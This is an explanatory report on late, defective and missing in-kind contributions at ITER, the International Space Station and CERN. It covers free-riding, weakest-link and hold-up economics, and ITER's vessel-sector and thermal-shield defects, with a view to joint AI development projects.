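# In-kind contribution shortfalls in ITER, the International Space Station and CERN, and what they suggest for joint AI development

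## What is an in-kind contribution, and what counts as a shortfall?

On 2 October 2026, a 440-tonne stainless steel section of the vacuum vessel reached the building site of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The vessel is the ring-shaped chamber that will hold the reactor's hot fuel. This section, sector 2, was the last of nine to arrive, according to ITER. Five of the sectors came from Europe and four from South Korea. Italian companies built sector 2 for Europe. Fusion for Energy, the EU body that orders Europe's parts, counted more than 15 firms in the supply chain and said the whole European order took over a decade of work (*ITER's Vacuum Vessel comes together*, 2026). ITER's six other members neither ordered sector 2 nor paid for it, but none of them will have a working reactor until it is installed.

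An in-kind contribution is a share of a joint project that a member provides as parts, services, staff or computing time instead of money. Governments have built most of ITER, nearly all of the International Space Station (ISS) and some of the machines at the physics laboratory CERN through in-kind contributions, but some of what they promised arrived late, did not meet specifications or never arrived. Published plans for joint AI projects now use these institutions as models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) lists CERN and ITER among its precedents and proposes "distributed in-kind contributions". *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, puts the cost of a European laboratory at €30–35 billion over three years. On 2 December 2026, seven European states and the European Commission launched such a laboratory,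 the European Future AI Initiative, which will combine public computing capacity with private investment (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026).

Definitions of "in-kind contribution" differ little. *D2.2 Model with rules for calculating and valuing in kind contributions* (2025), from the European Holocaust research network EHRI, compares the definitions that other research infrastructures use, and virtually all of them mention a transfer of value other than cash. ITER's founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), is more exact. It defines contributions in kind as the hardware, supplies and services that a member provides "in accordance with the agreed technical specifications", plus staff on loan from the members. Contributions in cash are payments into the ITER Organization's budget. On a strict reading, a member that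 ships a faulty part has not yet made that contribution.

A central organisation is the body, separate from the members, that designs, assembles and runs a joint project. In ITER, this is the ITER Organization. Each member supplies its parts through a domestic agency, such as Europe's Fusion for Energy. According to ITER, each agency has its own staff and budget and signs its own contracts with industry.

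A part is late only relative to a plan, such as the project's baseline, which is its officially approved scope, schedule and cost. The harm a late part does depends on the rest of the schedule, which may itself be wrong. ITER once aimed to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2025. Pietro Barabaschi, who became director-general in 2022, told the news agency AFP that this date "wasn't realistic in the first place", Nuclear Engineering International reported. A supplier that missed a delivery date under the old schedule therefore did not necessarily delay anyone.

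The critical path is the chain of tasks in which any delay postpones the whole project. At ITER, each vessel sector goes into one of two assembly tools, where workers add a thermal shield and two magnet coils. Cranes then lower the finished module into the reactor pit. During 2026, module 9 occupied a tool that sector 2, the last sector, needed. Jens Reich, who manages the assembly of the machine, therefore described module 9 as being on the critical path in ITER's *Tokamak assembly* (2026). The cranes took it out on 25 November, and sector 2 began assembly eight days later. A part that is not on the critical path can be weeks late with little effect on the other members.

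### Three projects and their funding

ITER is meant to show that fusion is scientifically and technically feasible as a peaceful source of energy. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed its treaty in November 2006, which took effect in 2007. They plan to run experiments for twenty years once the machine is operating. All seven members receive all the scientific results and intellectual property, however much they contribute.

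The ISS is a laboratory in low Earth orbit. Its partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states that act through the European Space Agency. Fifteen governments signed the partnership agreement in January 1998, the first module launched that November, and crews have lived on board continuously since November 2000.

CERN, near Geneva, is by far the oldest of the three. Its convention took effect on 29 September 1954, according to a resolution of its Council, the members' governing body (CERN, 2026). CERN builds and runs particle accelerators for basic research, including the 27-kilometre Large Hadron Collider. It has 25 member states, as well as associate members, including Brazil and Ukraine, that pay smaller sums.

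| Project | Main form of payment | How the members divide the cost | Where parts come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Parts: about nine-tenths of contributions | Europe about 45%, the six others about 9% each | Nearly the whole machine, including buildings |
| ISS | National hardware and barter | Each partner pays for what it builds; services in exchange cover much of the shared running cost | The whole station |
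| CERN | Cash | By national income: in 2026 Germany 20.4%, the United Kingdom 15.1%, France 13.0% | Some accelerator components and much of the detectors, from members and non-members |

Member states' cash contributions to CERN came to CHF 1,232 million for 2026, according to CERN's table. CERN also receives parts, including from countries that are not members. For the current upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider, it lists magnets from the Japanese laboratory KEK, a Chinese institute and a group of American laboratories under Fermilab. CERN's proposed next collider would cost about $18 billion, of which the member states might cover two-thirds. Banks (2026), in *CERN accepts $1bn in private cash towards Future Circular Collider*, suggests that China could supply components for it, much as countries do for ITER.

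ITER's nine-tenths in-kind share describes how the members split their contributions to the project, and a single year's accounts can differ greatly. For 2023, ITER recorded €541 million in cash and €82 million in kind. OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023) puts ITER's in-kind share at 80–90%, the highest among the projects it covered. The European Southern Observatory has the lowest share, as it runs almost entirely on cash and accepts parts in kind only for its instruments.

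### Why governments prefer to pay in parts

The most obvious reason to contribute in kind is that the money stays at home. Europe's domestic agency receives a budget from the EU and awards contracts to European companies, according to Fusion for Energy. Japan's agency signed 800 design and fabrication contracts with industry between 2007 and 2019, according to ITER. The shipbuilder HD Hyundai won the contract for South Korea's two vessel sectors in 2010, and Asia Business Daily's *HD Hyundai Heavy Industries Completes Fabrication of Core Component* reports that it won two more in 2016. ITER had first assigned those two additional sectors to Europe, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures*.

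In-kind contribution has little to do with saving money. A single buyer with a common fund would probably not have ordered one steel ring from two continents. The last Korean sector of ITER's vessel left the port of Ulsan on 24 August 2024, went round the Cape of Good Hope and reached the site on 8 November, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea completes delivery of ITER vessel sectors*. Manufacturing costs vary widely between countries, so ITER credits each part at a value that the members agreed in advance.

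In return for this inconvenience, members gain skills. Making parts of ITER prepares their laboratories and firms for the next step, a prototype power plant that each member may one day want to build. A member that contributed only money would formally own the results but have nobody at home with experience of work such as welding a vacuum vessel. The OECD paper also says that in-kind contributions build lasting capacity, and adds that they limit a member's financial responsibility to the part it promises, leaving some of the risk in the rest of the project to others. Contributing parts also keeps the host country from getting most of the business that other members' money creates.

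In-kind contributions are also easier to defend politically. The public funders that the OECD surveyed base their decisions first on national gains, such as competitiveness and scientific leadership, because they must justify spending taxpayers' money. A minister can defend an order placed with a domestic shipyard more easily than a transfer to an international body abroad, and a parliament will more readily vote for the order.

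Governments that pay in cash also watch where the money goes. CERN calculates a "return coefficient" for each country, which CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* defines as the country's percentage share of the value of supply contracts divided by its percentage share of the budget. A country with a coefficient below 1.00 counts as poorly balanced. Germany pays 20.4% of the dues, so it would need to win 20.4% of the supply business by value to reach 1.00. Unlike ITER, where each member chooses its own suppliers, CERN can choose the supplier itself.

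Most of these advantages go to the members, while the central organisation has to fit together parts that it did not buy. The OECD found that in-kind contributions make a project much harder to manage, and that the difficulty grows with the number of partners. Managers of the European Spallation Source, a neutron research facility in Sweden, reported that an in-kind share of 35% was "just about manageable", and ITER's share is more than twice as large.

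### Kinds and causes of shortfall

A shortfall is a promised contribution that is late, below specification, incomplete or never delivered. For example, Russia's service module for the ISS, which provided the first crew's living quarters, reached orbit in July 2000, about two years late.

A part below specification can be more awkward than a late one, because the project may already have counted it as delivered. In November 2022 Barabaschi announced defects in ITER's vessel sectors and thermal shields. The edges where workers were to weld the sectors together had the wrong dimensions, and cooling pipes on the shields had begun to corrode. Repairs to the shields ran from 2023 to July 2026. By ITER's account, repairs to the sector edges took nearly three years and ended in September 2026. Until they were repaired, these parts were in effect late, although some were already on site.

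Incomplete contributions are easiest to see when they are in cash. Ukraine, an associate member of CERN, paid the first of its two instalments for 2022 and, after the Russian invasion, asked the Council to excuse it from the second, of about CHF 500,000. Hardware can also go undelivered. Japan was still building a centrifuge module for the ISS when NASA cancelled it in 2005.

The causes are a separate matter from the kinds, and any of them can produce any kind of shortfall. The OECD mentions technical obstacles, financial obstacles, the departure of a partner and trouble in global supply chains. For governments that share a project, five causes need separate treatment:

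- deliberate free-riding, in which a member enjoys the project's benefits while choosing to pay less than its agreed share
- lack of money
- technical difficulty, including trouble at a supplier
- a change of government policy
- exclusion by the other partners

Free-riding is the cause of shortfalls that economists worry about most, and ITER's rules leave room for it, since a member with a 9% share receives all of the results. It is also the hardest cause to prove, because a government that would rather not contribute can blame a tight budget or a difficult weld, and outsiders often can't tell whether that is the real reason.

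Lack of money explains Ukraine's missing dues and Russia's late module. Technical difficulty explains much of the trouble with ITER's vessel. Changes of policy are harder to classify, because the country may be able to pay. The United Kingdom dropped out of ITER when it left Euratom, the European nuclear community, after Brexit. ITER still honours its existing contracts with British firms but signs no new ones. Switzerland took part through Europe's share until 2020 and returned as a member of Fusion for Energy on 1 January 2026. Neither country was a separate party to the treaty, so Europe still owed the same parts without them.

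In cases of exclusion, it is the partners who refuse a contribution that the contributor might have been willing to make. After the invasion of Ukraine, CERN's Council chose not to renew its cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired in November 2024. Russia is still in ITER, however, despite sanctions. The OECD attributes this to ITER's treaty, which does not let members leave during construction.

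The remedy for a shortfall depends on its cause. A penalty is a deterrent, so it can only influence a partner that can choose whether to deliver. It may persuade a free-rider to contribute, or make a new government reconsider leaving. A fine would make a partner that has run out of money even less able to deliver. A factory that cannot yet make a joint to the right dimensions needs engineers and time. If the partners have themselves excluded a contributor, they have nobody to penalise and need a replacement.

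CERN treated Ukraine as a partner that was unable to pay. It waived Ukraine's dues in full for each year from 2023 to 2026, and the member states covered the gap in proportion to their shares. The gap for 2026 is CHF 1,021,800. Germany's portion is about CHF 209,000, which adds less than 0.1 per cent to its regular dues of CHF 252 million. ITER's members could not have covered a missing vessel sector by each paying slightly more, because another factory would have had to build it.

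## Why does paying in parts invite late or missing delivery?

The economic theory of why countries underpay for joint ventures began with military alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) treated NATO's defence as a public good, which every member enjoys regardless of who pays for it. A member that raised another army division paid its full cost but received only part of the benefit, so it spent less than was best for the alliance as a whole.

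They imagined two allies with the same costs, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis has more to defend, so it keeps buying defence long after Little Atlantis would have stopped. That gives Little Atlantis more protection than it would have paid for, so in the simplest version of the model it spends nothing. In a more realistic version it spends something, but less than its size would suggest.

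The NATO figures for 1964 loosely fit this pattern. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between a country's size and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Portugal, though small, spent 7.7%, but it was also using its forces against the independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that such national benefits reduce free-riding.

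Fixed shares did not remove the problem. The United Nations assesses each member's dues by formula, yet in 1961 larger members tended to come closer than smaller ones to meeting their quotas, or to exceed them. ITER's treaty also fixes what each member owes, so a member cannot choose a smaller contribution as a NATO ally could choose a smaller army. It can still choose how early to place orders and whether to pay for overtime or a second supplier. The member pays for these efforts to deliver sooner, but the other six get much of the benefit.

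### Sums and weakest links

Some joint goods depend on the smallest contribution rather than the total. An army depends roughly on the total, so one missing battalion matters little. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), which corrects a 1983 article, gives the rule for "weakest-link" goods as X = min(x₁, x₂, …), where X is the amount everybody gets and each x is what one contributor provides. Hirshleifer's example, retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so building the other stretches any higher than that is wasted effort.

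An assembled machine is close to a weakest-link good because it can run only when the last essential part is ready. A member that delivers two years early does not bring the finishing date forward if another is two years late. Quality matters in the same way. Several nations make ITER's components, which must fit together precisely (*ITER cost and schedule still not pinned down*, Physics Today, 2016).

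The comparison is imperfect because a machine can sometimes start without all its parts. ITER had planned its first plasma for 2025 as a brief test, before workers added some of the shielding and a heat-exhaust system called the divertor, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The makers of those parts therefore had some spare time. Hirshleifer allowed for such intermediate cases with a formula that gives the smallest contribution the most weight but still counts the larger ones.

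The difference between the two kinds of good affects how many partners a project should want. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's effort. If effort adds up, the person with the most to gain relative to the burden of the work does all of it and the others free-ride. If reliability depends on the weakest link, the person with the least to gain relative to that burden sets the level for everybody. A bigger group therefore helps when effort adds up, because it is more likely to include someone who finds the work easy, but it lowers reliability in a weakest-link system, because it is also more likely to include someone who finds the work hard.

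### The price of a year's delay

Suppose that a partner can save an amount s by delivering its part a year late. The delay costs the project D, which consists mostly of standing cost: what the project spends on staff, sites and contracts whether or not work advances. The partner pays a share w of D. If it looks only at its own accounts, it postpones when

s > w × D

Let s be €20 million and D €200 million, both invented figures, and take shares like those in ITER.

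| Who decides | Share of the cost (w) | Cost of the delay to the decider (w × D) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small member | 9.1% | €18.2 million | Postpones |
| Large member | 45.6% | €91.2 million | Delivers on time |
| Single owner of the whole project | 100% | €200 million | Delivers on time |

The small member comes out €1.8 million ahead by saving €20 million at a total cost of €200 million, because the others pay €181.8 million of that cost. A single owner would pay the full €200 million, so it would not make this trade.

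The invented value of D is realistic. Nuclear Engineering International reported that ITER's head at the time put the combined running cost of the ITER Organization and the domestic agencies at about €200 million a year. Physics Today gave about €300 million for the central office's annual budget alone, though part of that budget pays for work that would go ahead during a delay. The choice of figure matters because, with D at €300 million, the small member would bear €27.3 million and deliver on time.

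The inequality also leaves out the late partner's own delay costs. The partner must keep its engineers and domestic agency going for another year and wait longer for the science. In the example, if these costs exceeded €1.8 million, they would reverse the small member's decision. Politics, however, can favour delay. A finance ministry may care more about €20 million this year than about a similar bill several years from now, particularly if another ministry will have to pay it.

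A larger simplification is to assume that the part is on the critical path and every other part is on time. If another member is already going to be a year late, one more late part adds nothing to D. Even the member with the 45.6% share might then as well save its €20 million. One expected delay can therefore lead other partners to deliver late when they would otherwise have been on time.

As a remedy, Olson and Zeckhauser proposed that members share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as they share its benefit. NATO did roughly this for its pipelines and supply depots, with each ally paying an agreed percentage of the cost of whatever the alliance built. Under this arrangement, the smaller members tended to give a larger share of their national income than the big ones, although the facilities were also in continental Europe and brought many of the smaller members business.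 If the members of the invented project shared the €20 million cost of delivering on time, a delay would save the small member only about €1.8 million and cost it €18.2 million, so it would want to deliver on time, as a single owner would. Under payment in kind, the member that makes a part normally bears the cost of speeding it up.

*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) models teams whose members cannot observe one another's effort and do not know how long the project will take. Free-riding leads members to put work off as well as do less of it, and the expected delay grows with the size of the team. Deadlines help in this model, but better monitoring may not.

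### The odds that everyone is on time

Delay is likely even when nobody is free-riding. If each of seven partners has a 90% chance of delivering on time, and their chances are independent, all seven will be on time in only 48% of cases (0.9 to the seventh power). For the whole project to have a 90% chance of being on time, each partner would need a 98.5% chance.

Schedulers call this effect merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US federal audit office (GAO), gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and adding a third such test lowers it to 22%. Real schedules have far more paths, and GAO mentions one milestone in the construction of a US Coast Guard cutter that depended on 57 tasks. Even if 57 independent tasks were each 99% likely to finish on time, the chance of meeting the milestone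 would be only 56%.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. The pandemic caused supply-chain and quality-control delays at ITER, according to Physics World, and such a shock can hit many suppliers at once. If each partner's overall reliability stays the same, common shocks raise the chance that everybody is on time, because the delays happen together. If the whole 10% risk came from shocks that delayed all seven partners, they would all be on time in 90% of cases. If a common shock had a 5% chance and the rest of each partner's risk were independent, the figure would be about 65%. But during a common shock, no partner is likely to have spare factory capacity to help the others.

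### Hold-up and weak enforcement

A partner that makes an irreplaceable part can also use its position to ask for more, which economists call hold-up. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day to use a press, and the owner installs it. The next-best customer there would pay only $3,500 a day. The publisher can then claim to be short of money and offer little more than $3,500, and the owner's best choice is to accept.

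The owner of the press can do the same to the publisher by claiming breakdowns or high maintenance costs, or by threatening to take the press away. The publisher might well win in court, but a newspaper loses money every day it cannot print during the case. Klein and colleagues note that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait more easily, generally do not.

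Governments that share a machine are in a position closer to the newspaper's. In the invented example, the small member's delay costs the others €181.8 million. They would gain by paying it anything less than that to deliver on time, and €1.8 million would make up for what it gives up by doing so. The member can bargain for any sum in between. Its partners had more choice before they spent their own money, because they could still have assigned the part to another country. Russia had a similarly strong bargaining position when its service module for the ISS was late. A supplier doesn't need to make an open threat, because it can report that costs have risen and that it cannot cover them.

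A company in this position can buy its supplier or take it to court, but governments cannot buy one another and their legal remedies are slow. Under ITER's *Settlement of disputes*, members use consultation, mediation or other procedures such as arbitration, and they decide together which to use. A government with a weak case has little reason to agree quickly on a procedure.

Varian identifies a problem that even a willing court would face. When the outcome depends on the partners' total effort, it is enough to fine whoever could have prevented the failure at the lowest cost. When it depends on the partner that makes the least effort, the partners need a rule under which a partner pays damages only if its effort fell below an agreed standard. Someone has to set that standard and determine who failed to meet it.

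Expulsion is a weak threat. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that allies usually lose by driving a member out, so the member has little reason to believe they will do it. The threat is even weaker when partners are building a machine together, because expelling the member responsible for a missing part does not get them the part.

### Reasons to deliver on time

Weakest-link theory also gives grounds for optimism. Unlike a small ally, who can leave the fighting to a big one, an islander who leaves a gap in the dyke floods their own land. In Hirshleifer's model, the partners therefore match one another's contributions, up to a limit set by the partner that wants the least. Brooks reproduces a two-person version in which each player gives up 1 to contribute and receives 2 if both contribute, for a net gain of 1. If only one contributes, that player loses 1 and the other gains nothing, so neither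 player benefits from leaving the work to the other.

The delay inequality is compatible with this. A member whose w × D is greater than s will deliver on time if it expects the others to. If s is greater for one member, that member will be late whatever the others do, and the rest then have no reason to hurry.

Experiments support the prediction that players will match each other's contributions, but mainly for small groups or for players who move in turn. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had subjects move in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the theory that weakest-link goods attract the least free-riding. Varian's model suggests that the sequence matters because whoever goes first can count on the other to match, so neither has to settle for a poor outcome out of caution.

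When people choose simultaneously, large groups coordinate much less well than pairs. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* brings together experiments in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and everyone's earnings depend on the lowest pick. In Weber's version, each player earns 90 cents if all choose 7. A player who chooses 7 loses 30 cents if anyone else chooses 1, whereas choosing 1 guarantees a gain of 30 cents. By the fifth round of the earlier experiments, 86% of the 37 pairs had settled on 7, while 22 of the 24 groups with six or more players had fallen to 1. Weber got several groups of twelve to do better by starting with two players and gradually adding others who had watched the earlier rounds.

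ITER's seven members are better placed to coordinate than most of these players because they can talk to one another, although Weber notes that large groups find coordination hard even then. To coordinate, each member has to believe that the others will be on time. ITER's old target of 2025, which Barabaschi later called unrealistic, is unlikely to have encouraged that belief.

Brooks objects to the idea of matching because an islander can instead build a dyke around their own land. On a square island divided equally between two people, this takes three side-lengths of dyke instead of two, but the builder no longer depends on the neighbour. A partner in a joint project can protect itself similarly with a backup design or a national programme. It is then less vulnerable to others' delays and probably less worried about its own.

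Reputation is a further reason to deliver. Klein and colleagues argue that firms rely heavily on the threat to take their business elsewhere, because complete contracts cost too much to write and enforce. Governments also meet again in other projects, and work can move between them during a single project. HD Hyundai, for example, won two vessel sectors that ITER had first assigned to Europe. The threat of losing work is weaker when the partners intend to build a machine only once and have already placed most of the orders.

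Firms and laboratories that want the work probably matter more. They give a government a national benefit from its contribution, much as Angola gave Portugal a reason to keep a larger army. A government that funds a part to build up its own industry loses some of that benefit if it postpones the order, so it saves less from delay than its budget shows and may even lose overall. This may help explain why deliveries for ITER's vessel do not follow the pattern free-riding would produce. South Korea, with its small share, delivered its last sector almost two years before Europe, which had by far the most to lose from delay.

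## What went wrong with the parts that ITER's members delivered?

South Korea delivered its vessel sectors well before Europe did, but the first three were out of tolerance. The thermal shields, also from South Korea, had cracks in their cooling pipes. ITER therefore spent years repairing parts it already had on site. The way ITER counts members' contributions partly determines how much of this was South Korea's problem and how much was all the members'.

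### How a part earns credit

A contribution begins with a procurement arrangement, which the ITER Organization's *Annual Report 2022* defines as an agreement with a domestic agency that authorises work to develop and manufacture the installation. According to Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), the companies the agency hires usually send the finished part directly to the ITER Organization, which decides whether to accept it.

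Each arrangement has an agreed value, which the parties divide among milestones. When an agency reaches a milestone, the ITER Organization checks the documents and releases the credit for it. It records the credit in ITER Units of Account, a currency that exists only inside the project. A member has met its obligation under an arrangement once it has earned the full value, "independently of the actual cost incurred".

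Sector 9 of the vessel, one of Europe's five, shows what this rule means for a supplier. In early 2025 two defects came to light that Fusion for Energy's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) describes as "extremely severe". Workers had to cut two additional openings in the outer shell and make deep repairs to the welds. The agency feared a delay to the whole project, so it reorganised the remaining work to do more of it in parallel. Under ITER's rule, none of this raised the credit for the sector. Fusion for Energy or its Italian contractors bore the extra cost, depending on their contract, and the other six members paid none of it.

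Contractors try to pass such costs on to the agency. In June 2025 a company working on ITER's buildings claimed extra costs from Fusion for Energy, whose project managers agreed to cover up to €1.5 million of them. The dispute continued, and in January 2026 the two sides asked a panel of adjudicators for informal help.

Each member bears the cost of its own manufacturing problems, but the ITER Organization manages a Reserve Fund that pays the agencies for changes it requested after 5 March 2015. Since the members jointly finance the ITER Organization, they in effect share the cost of these changes. An agency therefore has a financial reason to present an overrun as the result of a changed requirement. The sums are small so far, at least for Europe. Fusion for Energy recorded €5.8 million from the fund in 2025, against operational expenses of €650 million.

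Credit values also cause problems when work moves between members. Europe transferred some of its procurement duties to Japan and pays for them in annual cash instalments. Japan asked for more, and in January 2014 the two sides agreed on another €75 million, which suggests the original terms did not cover what Japan expected to spend. Fusion for Energy paid most of this in 2020 and expected to pay the last €3.8 million in 2026.

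### Why nobody knows the total cost

The credits show how much of the promised work the members have completed, but not what it cost. Each member spends its own money at its own wages and prices. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* (2023) warns that the exact cost in dollars or euros may therefore never be known. The first three estimates below come from that article. The 2022 figure is from Parltrack, a website that follows the European Parliament, and the last is from Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (2026).

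| Year | Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ITER's director-general | Whole project to 2035 | $25 billion |
| 2017 | European Union | Europe's share to 2035 | €18.1 billion |
| 2018 | US Department of Energy | Whole project at American costs, without operations in 2025–35 | $65 billion |
| 2022 | Fusion for Energy | Europe's obligations, in 2022 prices | €19.1 billion |
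| 2025 | European Court of Auditors | Europe's contribution | €25.8 billion |

ITER's estimate of $25 billion and the American estimate of $65 billion are for the same machine. The American estimate assumes that American firms do all the work and adds a large contingency, which ITER's does not. If Europe's €18.1 billion bought 45% of the machine, building all of it at European prices would cost about €40 billion. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whose prices to use, and is little guide to how well the project is going. A separate problem is that the 2022 estimate still relied on the milestones and costs of 2016.

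Europe's estimates in constant prices are a better guide to overruns. In 2010 EU governments approved about €6.6 billion, in 2008 prices, for Europe's share of construction. Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns* reports that Fusion for Energy put the figure at €12 billion in its accounts for 2019. Fusion for Energy's estimate at the end of 2025 was €16.0 billion, still in 2008 prices. That is almost two and a half times the original amount for the same share, about 45%. Some of the increase pays for additional work and for cash contributions to the ITER Organization, so it isn't all overrun on parts. The EU budget covers most of the increase, and France, as the host country, pays a fifth of Europe's construction costs.

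### Vessel sectors that did not match

World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) confirms that two vessel sectors were transferred from Europe to South Korea in 2016. This reduced Europe's share from seven sectors to five and raised South Korea's from two to four. Each sector is a 40-degree wedge more than 14 metres high. Factories build it in four segments and join them with more than 1.6 kilometres of welding, to tolerances of a few millimetres.

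Welding can pull steel out of shape, and the first Korean sectors came out with the wrong dimensions. World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* (2022) reports that the outer shell exceeded the specified limits in several places. This changed the shape of the "field joints", the edges where workers on site will weld one sector to the next. ITER had ordered automated welding tools made for these joints, but the tools could not properly reach the irregular edges. Workers had to fill in the hollows and grind down the high points to repair them.

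Physics Today dates the discovery of this problem to 2020, two years before ITER announced it. ITER nevertheless went ahead with assembly. Crews spent 18 months building sector module 6, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Record performance brings ITER assembly back on track*. In May 2022, after months of planning, a team of 50 lowered it into the reactor pit in a lift of 1,380 tonnes. Measurements afterwards showed that the module was correctly aligned. ITER intended to repair the edges in the pit, and might have done so if not for the thermal shields.

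### Cracks in the thermal shields

The thermal shields are panels about 20 millimetres thick that help insulate the superconducting magnets, which operate at minus 269 °C. Pipes welded to the panels carry the coolant. In November 2021 a helium test revealed a leak in a piece delivered to ITER in 2020. World Nuclear News reports that bending and welding had left the pipes under stress and that traces of chlorine near the welds slowly corroded the metal, which together caused cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep. Physics Today attributes the fault to poor surface preparation before welding.

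Because the reaction was slow, a panel without a leak could still develop one later, perhaps after workers had sealed it inside the machine. Barabaschi said ITER had to assume that the fault was widespread, because "the risk is too high". ITER decided to replace all of the cooling pipes, about 23 kilometres in total. Tim Luce, its head of science and operation, told Physics Today that the shields would have been extremely difficult to fix if the defects had emerged only after assembly.

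Workers could not replace the pipes on module 6 while it was in the pit, so they removed it in July 2023, 14 months after installing it. ITER also had to dismantle a second module in its assembly tool and remove another vessel sector from a tool before work on that sector could continue.

Faulty parts also delayed work on sound ones because each module combines parts from several members. In module 7, for example, South Korea supplied the vessel sector and thermal panels, while Europe and Japan supplied the two magnet coils. If the panels need new pipes, the coils have to come off too, even if they are well made. This is a weakest-link problem, made harder because a part can fail after others have been attached to it.

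### Who paid for the repairs?

ITER's credit rule and its treaty both suggest that South Korea should pay for the repairs, since the rule makes each member bear the cost of making its own parts to specification and the treaty requires parts to meet the agreed specifications. It is less clear who actually paid. In June 2023 Barabaschi wrote in the ITER Organization's annual report that it was holding competitive tenders for the recovery work and would sign contracts soon, which suggests that the organization bought at least some of the repairs itself. If it paid from its ordinary budget and recovered nothing, South Korea bore only about €9 million of every €100 million spent, and Europe about €45 million.

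It is uncertain whether anyone recovered money for the Korean parts. The ITER Organization might have recovered it from South Korea's agency, which might in turn have claimed it from the manufacturers. Such claims are possible, since Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, held €111 million in performance guarantees from its suppliers at the end of 2025, and its revenue includes damages that suppliers pay under their contracts.

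Even a full refund would have covered only the repairs. The other members also paid to keep the project going during the delay and to take apart and reassemble modules that contained their own defect-free components. ITER's credit system does not charge a supplier for those costs.

### The regulator's hold

In February 2022, before ITER announced either defect, France's nuclear safety authority ordered a halt to assembly, Physics Today reported. The authority questioned whether the machine had enough radiation shielding. Concrete three metres thick already surrounded the reactor pit, and the authority worried that adding more would make the reactor too heavy for its supports. It was also concerned about the vessel's welds.

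The order did not stop all assembly work, since module 6 went into the pit three months later. ITER hoped for a release in autumn 2022, but in June 2023 a spokesperson for the authority said ITER had still not answered its concerns satisfactorily. Installation of modules resumed in April 2025. Fusion for Energy still warns that further demands from the regulator could be expensive.

Only the concern about welds had much to do with the parts the members supplied. Shielding and weight are matters of overall design, which is the ITER Organization's responsibility. The organization also holds the nuclear licence and is the only party that deals with the regulator. Assembly could therefore have stopped even if a member had delivered every part on time and to specification.

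### Two baselines and a ten-year slip

ITER was first due to produce plasma in 2018. In 2016 its governing council moved this to 2025, with experiments using tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen needed for full fusion power, to begin in 2035. Under the June 2024 plan, which abandoned the 2025 milestone, research will start in 2034 and fusion with deuterium, another form of hydrogen, in 2035. According to Science Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER have increased legal, technical*, EU auditors estimate that assembly will finish in 2035 instead of 2025 and that the whole project will close in 2059 instead of 2042.

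The scientific results are delayed by less than the ten-year slip suggests. The old plan had a brief test in 2025, followed by a two-year pause to install more equipment. The new plan installs more of that equipment before the first experiments. The Daily Climate's *Delays and cost overruns challenge nuclear fusion project* gives 2039 as the new completion date, four years after the old date for tritium.

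The cost of the change is less certain than its dates. The auditors estimated an additional €4.2 billion for the EU and the other funders of Europe's agency, while Physics World reported about €5 billion for ITER. In June 2024 the council let ITER use the new baseline as a working plan but expressly left the overall cost undecided. Fusion for Energy's accounts refer to an updated project cost that the council approved in June 2025, although another passage in the accounts still describes the new figures as unapproved.

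### Separating the causes

The defects made ITER's delay longer, but the order of events shows that they cannot have been the original reason for missing the 2025 target. ITER's leaders warned in 2020 that they could not meet that date, and in July 2022 they were already planning a new schedule. The defects became public that November. In its annual report for 2022, the ITER Organization blamed supply trouble during the pandemic, late manufacture of first-of-a-kind parts, and difficulties in assembling them. It expected the defects to add to these delays, but did not say how many months each cause added.

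Late manufacture was a serious problem in Europe. Fusion for Energy ordered its sectors of the vessel in 2010. At the end of 2022, ITER reported that the five European sectors were between 84% and 98% complete. The first did not arrive until October 2024, and the last came two years later. The Korean repairs took place over much of the same period. Luce pointed out in 2023 that ITER needed only three repaired sectors to restart assembly and could repair the rest during assembly. Perfect Korean sectors would therefore have saved less time than the repairs took, because ITER would still have had to wait for the European ones.

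The pandemic's effect is harder to assess. An ITER spokesperson told Physics Today that it accounted for much of the delay, but it seems to have had less effect on Europe's costs. Fusion for Energy estimates that pandemic supply problems and inflation after the invasion of Ukraine together added €224 million, in 2008 prices, while its estimate of construction costs has risen by about €4 billion since the 2019 accounts.

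ITER also changed the design in 2023, when it decided to line the reactor with tungsten instead of beryllium, partly because beryllium is toxic but mainly because tungsten is more relevant to future power plants. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the switch immediately added large costs but should save money later. ITER also decided to test magnet coils at their operating temperature before installing them, which takes time but reduces the risk of a worse delay later.

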